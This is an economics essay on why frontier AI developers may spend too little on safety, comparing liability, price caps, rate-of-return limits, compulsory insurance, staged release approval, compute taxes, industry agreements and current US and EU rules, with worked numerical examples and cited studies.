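Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Its safety policy lets staff report violations anonymously and provides for an annual outside review of whether the company has followed its procedures. These controls help to enforce the policy, but the board can relax it after only consulting the Trust. Semafor reports that after the change in February, a board member defended more flexible responses as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

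OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. Investors who had reached the cap had no financial reason to press for more profit at the expense of safety, but until then their incentives were the same as any other shareholder's. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares when it reorganised in 2025. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could also increase the pressure for growth, since a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are partly paid in shares.

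Investors who own shares in many companies might want more safety than a founder does. Suppose a safeguard costs a provider $10 million and prevents $50 million of losses at other companies. A fund that owns 1 per cent of all of them loses $100,000 on its shares in the provider but avoids $500,000 of losses on the rest. A founder whose wealth is all in the provider bears only the loss. The fund has less reason to prevent harm that does not reduce company profits, such as fake intimate images. If it owns shares in several AI providers, it would also benefit if they competed less and charged higher prices.

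## Which measures correct which cause

A company's mission or investors may lead it to do more for safety than profit requires. A government can also change what is profitable by charging companies for harm, capping their prices, setting minimum standards or requiring insurance. Each measure acts on one cause of too little safety and can leave the others in place or make them worse.

### One measure, several causes

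In the earlier example with quality, safety and harm to outsiders, an unregulated firm charges 0.63 and pays for none of the harm. The table shows how it responds to different measures. The price cap is 0.40. The minimum for safety alone is 0.225, the best level at the firm's unregulated sales. The two minimums in the second-to-last row are the best levels at the capped price.

| Measure | Sales | Quality | Safety | Total harm | Total benefit minus all costs |
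|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.298 |
| Charge for all harm | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.100 | 0.266 |
| Price cap | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.189 | 0.297 |
| Minimum safety | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.116 | 0.313 |
| Price cap and minimum safety | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.328 |
| Price cap, minimum quality and minimum safety | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.151 | 0.403 |
| Social optimum | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.168 | 0.416 |

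The charge for harm more than triples safety, but it raises the price, which was already too high, from 0.63 to 0.76. The price cap brings in more buyers but halves both quality and safety, because the firm earns less from each improvement. Buyers and the firm together gain 0.046 from the cap, and outsiders lose about the same amount.

The cap works much better with minimums for both quality and safety, and the three together close 89 per cent of the gap between the unregulated result and the social optimum. But to set them, a regulator would have to know how much buyers value quality, how much harm the product does and how much it costs to prevent that harm. Reaching the optimum would also require a subsidy, since a price of 0.19 would not cover the cost of development.

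### Price caps and quality

According to Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, people have argued for regulating quality as well as price because a price-regulated monopoly tends to supply too little quality. Sellers can also get around a price cap by changing what they sell. Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, recall that American manufacturers put less candy in each bar when the government controlled prices during the Second World War. Japan limited doctors' fees per visit, so doctors often split an injection in half to make the patient come back.

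A cap on the price per token would invite the same response, because customers want finished tasks, not tokens. If a task takes a million tokens at $10 per million, a cap of $6 should save the customer $4. But if the provider switches to a model that is cheaper to run and needs two million tokens for the same task, the customer pays $12. Mulligan and Tsui analyse competitive markets, so their results do not apply directly to a firm with market power, though such a firm could respond in the same way.

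Evidence from regulated industries is more mixed. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, reviewed studies of American telephone companies whose regulators had switched from limiting profits to rewarding efficiency. Some aspects of service improved and others got worse.

### Spence's case for limiting the rate of return

Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might suit markets where the firm chooses quality. Under such regulation, the firm can set its price, but its profit cannot exceed a fixed percentage of its invested capital.

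Suppose the limit on the firm's return is 10 per cent and capital costs it 8 per cent. A firm with $1 billion of capital may earn $100 million. If it could earn more than that without the limit, it has a reason to invest more. Each additional $100 million of capital lets it keep another $10 million of profit at a cost of $8 million. When better quality requires capital, the firm may therefore improve its product beyond the point where the marginal buyer would pay for it. This counteracts the Spence distortion, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the average buyer would pay.

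However, nothing in rate-of-return regulation makes the firm stop at the right level of quality. In *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, Besanko (1988) finds that under plausible conditions this regulation raises quality for every buyer, and for some above the social optimum. Buyers gain overall, and so does society if the permitted return is close to what the monopolist would earn without regulation.

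*Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) compares three remedies for a monopolist that sells several versions of a product. It finds that limiting the rate of return raises quality if the better versions are capital-intensive but lowers it if the worse ones are. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because data centres are capital and the salaries of people who look for dangerous behaviour are not. A provider under such a limit would gain from building a larger model but not from hiring testers, so its models might become more capable without becoming safer.

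A limit on profit can still do better than a cap on price when all users share the same quality, as they do with a safeguard built into a model. In the weekly-access example, a more reliable model costs $7 more per buyer and is worth $8 more to the average buyer. A price cap of $60 prevents this improvement, while a limit on profit lets the firm make it and charge $67. *Coasean Quality of Regulated Goods* (Moszoro, 2016) reaches this conclusion for services such as railways and water, but assumes that the amount bought never changes. In the example, some buyers who barely found access worth its price would leave, because the improvement is worth only about $6 to them.

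### Finding out what the average buyer values

Regulators of electricity networks have tried to solve Spence's information problem directly. They estimate what reliability is worth to customers and pay the company accordingly. Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility*, describes schemes that add this amount to the company's permitted revenue:

strength of the incentive × average value of quality to customers × (actual quality − target quality).

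Great Britain's electricity regulator valued each undelivered megawatt-hour at £16,000. The main transmission company in England and Wales had a target of 316 undelivered megawatt-hours a year. In 2013–14 it failed to deliver 135, and it earned about £2.9 million for beating the target. Norway's values vary with the customer group and the time and length of the interruption.

By 2016, 18 European countries rewarded both low costs and good quality in electricity distribution, up from three in 1999. Most had started with costs alone and added quality three or four years later.

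A similar bonus could work for AI failures that are frequent and easy to count, such as service outages or wrong answers on a standard test. It would work badly for catastrophes, because years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. A provider could collect the bonus every year while taking a large risk.

### Liability and limited assets

Liability addresses external harm by making firms pay for it. Choi and colleagues showed that when there is only one provider, it should sometimes pay for only part of the harm. But a court can't collect more than the firm has, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

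Suppose a provider has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs outsiders $100 billion. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance, which is worth $100 million a year to society. But the provider can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $10 million a year in expected payments, and it does not adopt the safeguard. Doubling the damages would not change that decision, because the provider already cannot pay them in full.

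A negligence rule gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes the required care pays nothing. Adding the safeguard would eliminate the provider's whole expected payment of $20 million a year instead of half of it. The provider would then need assets of $15 billion to find the safeguard worthwhile, compared with $30 billion under strict liability. But courts would have to know that the safeguard was worth having and be able to tell whether the provider had used it.

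The largest AI companies are valued at much more than $30 billion. But much of that value is expected future profit, which would shrink after a disaster, just when victims needed compensation. A small company that runs a powerful open-weight model may have almost no assets to pay compensation with.

### Compulsory insurance

If a law required the provider to insure against the whole $100 billion, the insurer would charge at least $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The provider would spend $30 million on the safeguard to save $100 million in premiums. Insurance could therefore give a firm a reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for itself.

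However, the insurer must be able to check whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way. The provider then saves nothing by being careful, and loses even the $10 million incentive it had when its own assets were at stake. Economists call this moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. For small failures and faulty products, customers already give the firm a reason to be careful.

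Several things could lead frontier AI developers to spend too little on safety. They may lack the assets to pay for a catastrophe, they race for market share, and their safety research also benefits competitors. They share a reputation that one bad accident could ruin, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would profit from safety research that made any of them less likely to have an accident, so it would have a reason to pay for work that no single developer would fund.

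Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear by itself, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. Trout therefore favours a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes, meant to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The duty would rule out a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because that company would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

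Nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes, so premiums for compulsory insurance would depend on judgement, and a single insurer would probably not have $100 billion to pay out. Compulsory insurance also would not reduce the provider's markup, and it could raise the price of access if premiums grew with the number of users.

### Why a tax fails when beliefs are hidden

Insurers, regulators and developers may disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. The developer can release a model to everyone or first test it on a limited group of users. The test results then inform a decision on wider release.

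A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would work only if the developer and the regulator expected the same amount of harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million. The regulator expects it to cause $150 million of harm, but the developer expects only $50 million. The developer releases the model because it expects to pay $50 million in tax.

The regulator could instead charge its own estimate, $150 million, in advance, and the developer would not release the model. But a tax set in advance still gives the wrong amount of testing. In an invented example, a test on 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of revealing whether a model is safe, a test on 40,000 has a 20 per cent chance, and a test on a million is certain to reveal it. Knowing whether the model is safe is worth $20 million to society, and each test user adds $50 of expected harm, after subtracting the benefits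 of using the model. The best of these tests is the one with 40,000 users.

Two developers would each earn $100 million from a general release if a test cleared their model. One thinks its model has a 40 per cent chance of being safe, and the other thinks its model has an 80 per cent chance. The second developer values the test more, so it wants more test users. If a tax makes the developers lose $150 on each test user, the first tests on about 18,000 people and the second on about 71,000. The right tax is lower for the first developer than for the second, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Asking won't help, because either developer could pay less tax by claiming to be pessimistic.

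The regulator can avoid the problem by capping each developer at 40,000 test users. Without a tax, both developers would want at least that many, so both test on exactly 40,000. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy.

1. If expected harm is low, the regulator permits immediate release. Otherwise, it permits a test on a limited number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

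This also works when a firm's assets are limited, because the regulator does not need to collect damages afterwards. In the paper's extension on limited liability, a tax on actual harm does not lead to the right decision on either testing or general release, while a tax on expected harm corrects only the decision on general release.

The policy's success depends on the regulator's judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model the regulator cannot be too pessimistic. A real regulator could be, and would then keep useful models off the market. The limit's advantage over a tax is also narrower than it may seem, since they show that a tax with sudden jumps would do as well if it penalized every number of test users except the right one.

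The same economists reached a different conclusion in an earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023). They found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and recommended combining testing with liability. The best policy evidently depends on how one models the testing.

The 2026 model also leaves out the Spence distortion. In it, all households value the AI equally, so the monopolist charges each one the full value and excludes nobody. Approval of this kind addresses harm to outsiders and optimism about risk, but high prices would need a separate measure. If a release cannot be undone, as with an open-weight model, the regulator cannot use what it learns later and can only allow or forbid the release at the start.

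### Minimum standards and audits

A minimum standard can restore quality that a firm removed to protect the price of a better version. In the earlier example with casual and keen buyers, the firm cut the cheaper version's quality from 4 to 3. A required minimum of 4 would reverse this, costing the firm $100 in profit but saving keen buyers $200 in total. The 1988 article on multiproduct firms also finds that a minimum raises quality for the buyers who care least about it and leaves the best version unchanged. A price ceiling improves the cheaper version too, but it makes the best one worse.

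The main safety advantage of a standard is that it protects outsiders whether or not buyers would pay for their protection. It also applies to rivals, so no firm loses customers by complying. But Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard that applies only to downstream firms can make the final product less safe.

Audits address a different cause, which is that buyers and regulators cannot see what a firm does. They also make standards enforceable, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a provider saves $20 million by leaving out a required safeguard, and an audit has a one in four chance of detecting the omission. The provider will comply only if the fine exceeds $80 million. Better audits reduce the fine needed, and if an audit were certain to detect the omission, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

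An audit without a standard can confirm that a provider keeps its promises, which helps buyers who care about them, but it gives the provider no reason to promise more protection for strangers.

### The price of computing power

Governments could also act on computing power, which developers need for both capability and safety. A tax on it would slow everyone down, but Jensen and colleagues show that it could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Their model of competing developers uses two formulas:

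performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Here, safety is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work pays off. A higher θ means that a more capable system is harder to make safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price of computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if

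θ > α/β.

Suppose cheaper computing power lets a developer double what it spends on each kind of work. This multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the chance of disaster start at 10 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1 against. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 11.7 per cent, so making computing power more expensive would help. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1 and the chance falls to 8.5 per cent, so a higher price would do harm.

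Jensen and colleagues found the condition by solving the model numerically, and no one has measured θ for frontier models. They note that there is much less research on how computing power improves safety than on how it improves performance. A tax on computing would also make safety work such as OpenAI's monitoring more expensive. Exempting safety work would avoid this, but it would give firms a reason to label more of their work as safety.

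Subsidising a single developer can also help. With a large enough subsidy, it gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to race, and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy may instead increase the danger. Even a successful subsidy would create a dominant firm with more power to raise prices and restrict sales.

### Agreements between firms

Developers could also agree to slow the race. In the earlier race example, based on Choi and colleagues, both firms released immediately, although each would have earned more if both had tested first. A binding agreement to test would make both firms better off and also protect the public.

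*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers can cooperate. They can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They can also report accidents and near-misses to each other, exchange safety methods, share computing power, write common standards, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs an information-sharing scheme for its members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

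These agreements correct harm that firms do to one another, such as the pressure to rush or the damage one firm's accident does to every firm's reputation. They don't make firms account for harm to outsiders. In the weekly example at the start, a second week of testing was best for society but lowered the firms' joint profit, so firms that decided together would still stop after one week.

Antitrust law treats the forms of cooperation differently. American courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, whatever their purpose. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its effects on competition. Sharing test results therefore carries fairly little legal risk, unless firms also exchange information about prices or future products. A joint pause is riskier because it limits what firms sell. A safety motive is not enough to make an agreement legal. In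 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Until 2024, the American antitrust agencies acknowledged in their guidelines that consumers can benefit when competitors work together. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety the law allows. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty may deter firms even from lawful cooperation, and proposes new guidance or legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

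Antitrust law's caution is reasonable in this market because closed-model developers compete mainly by improving their models, so an agreement to postpone new ones can work like an agreement to raise prices. If 40,000 customers would each gain $5 a week from a new model, a four-week delay costs them $800,000. The delay is worth that cost if the firms use it to prevent greater harm, but not if they use it to sell the old model for longer.

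Regular meetings could also make it easier for firms to collude on prices. In the weekly-access example, suppose competition holds the price at $25, and an agreement on safety leads the firms to charge the monopoly price of $60. The number of buyers falls from 75,000 to 40,000, and society loses about $0.8 million a week. The agreement would have to prevent more harm than that to be worthwhile. A legal exemption would be safer if it covered testing, accidents and safety methods but not prices or sales plans, and if an outsider could check that firms used an agreed delay for safety work.

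### Current rules by cause

Most current rules for frontier developers address external harm or hidden information. None of those below limits what providers can charge.

| Rule | Main requirement | Cause it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Harm to outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Hidden information |
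| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Hidden information |
| Illinois audit law | Outside checks on developers | Claims that nobody can verify |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Weak oversight within firms |

The EU's duties come closest to a minimum standard. Felstead observes that they raise safety practices in a coordinated way, which reduces competitive pressure without requiring rivals to make a deal. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test systems under supervision, with the first stage of their policy. The Act lacks the second stage for general-purpose models, because providers can release them without a regulator's approval.

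California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both should make providers easier to compare, but their fines are small. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation, so in the audit example that fine would not deter a firm that saved $20 million by breaking a rule once. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

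The United States relies mainly on general liability law to address harm that has already happened, as in California's case against OpenAI. Guerreiro and colleagues consider liability reasonable where developers know much more than regulators and courts can make developers pay. It works least well for catastrophes, because a developer's assets may not cover the damage, and for harm that victims can't trace to a particular model.

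Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Because several close rivals signed it, each has less reason to fear losing customers by complying. But the accord has no legal force, so a firm that breaks it pays no fine, and earlier pledges to pause lasted only until the firms that made them changed their minds.
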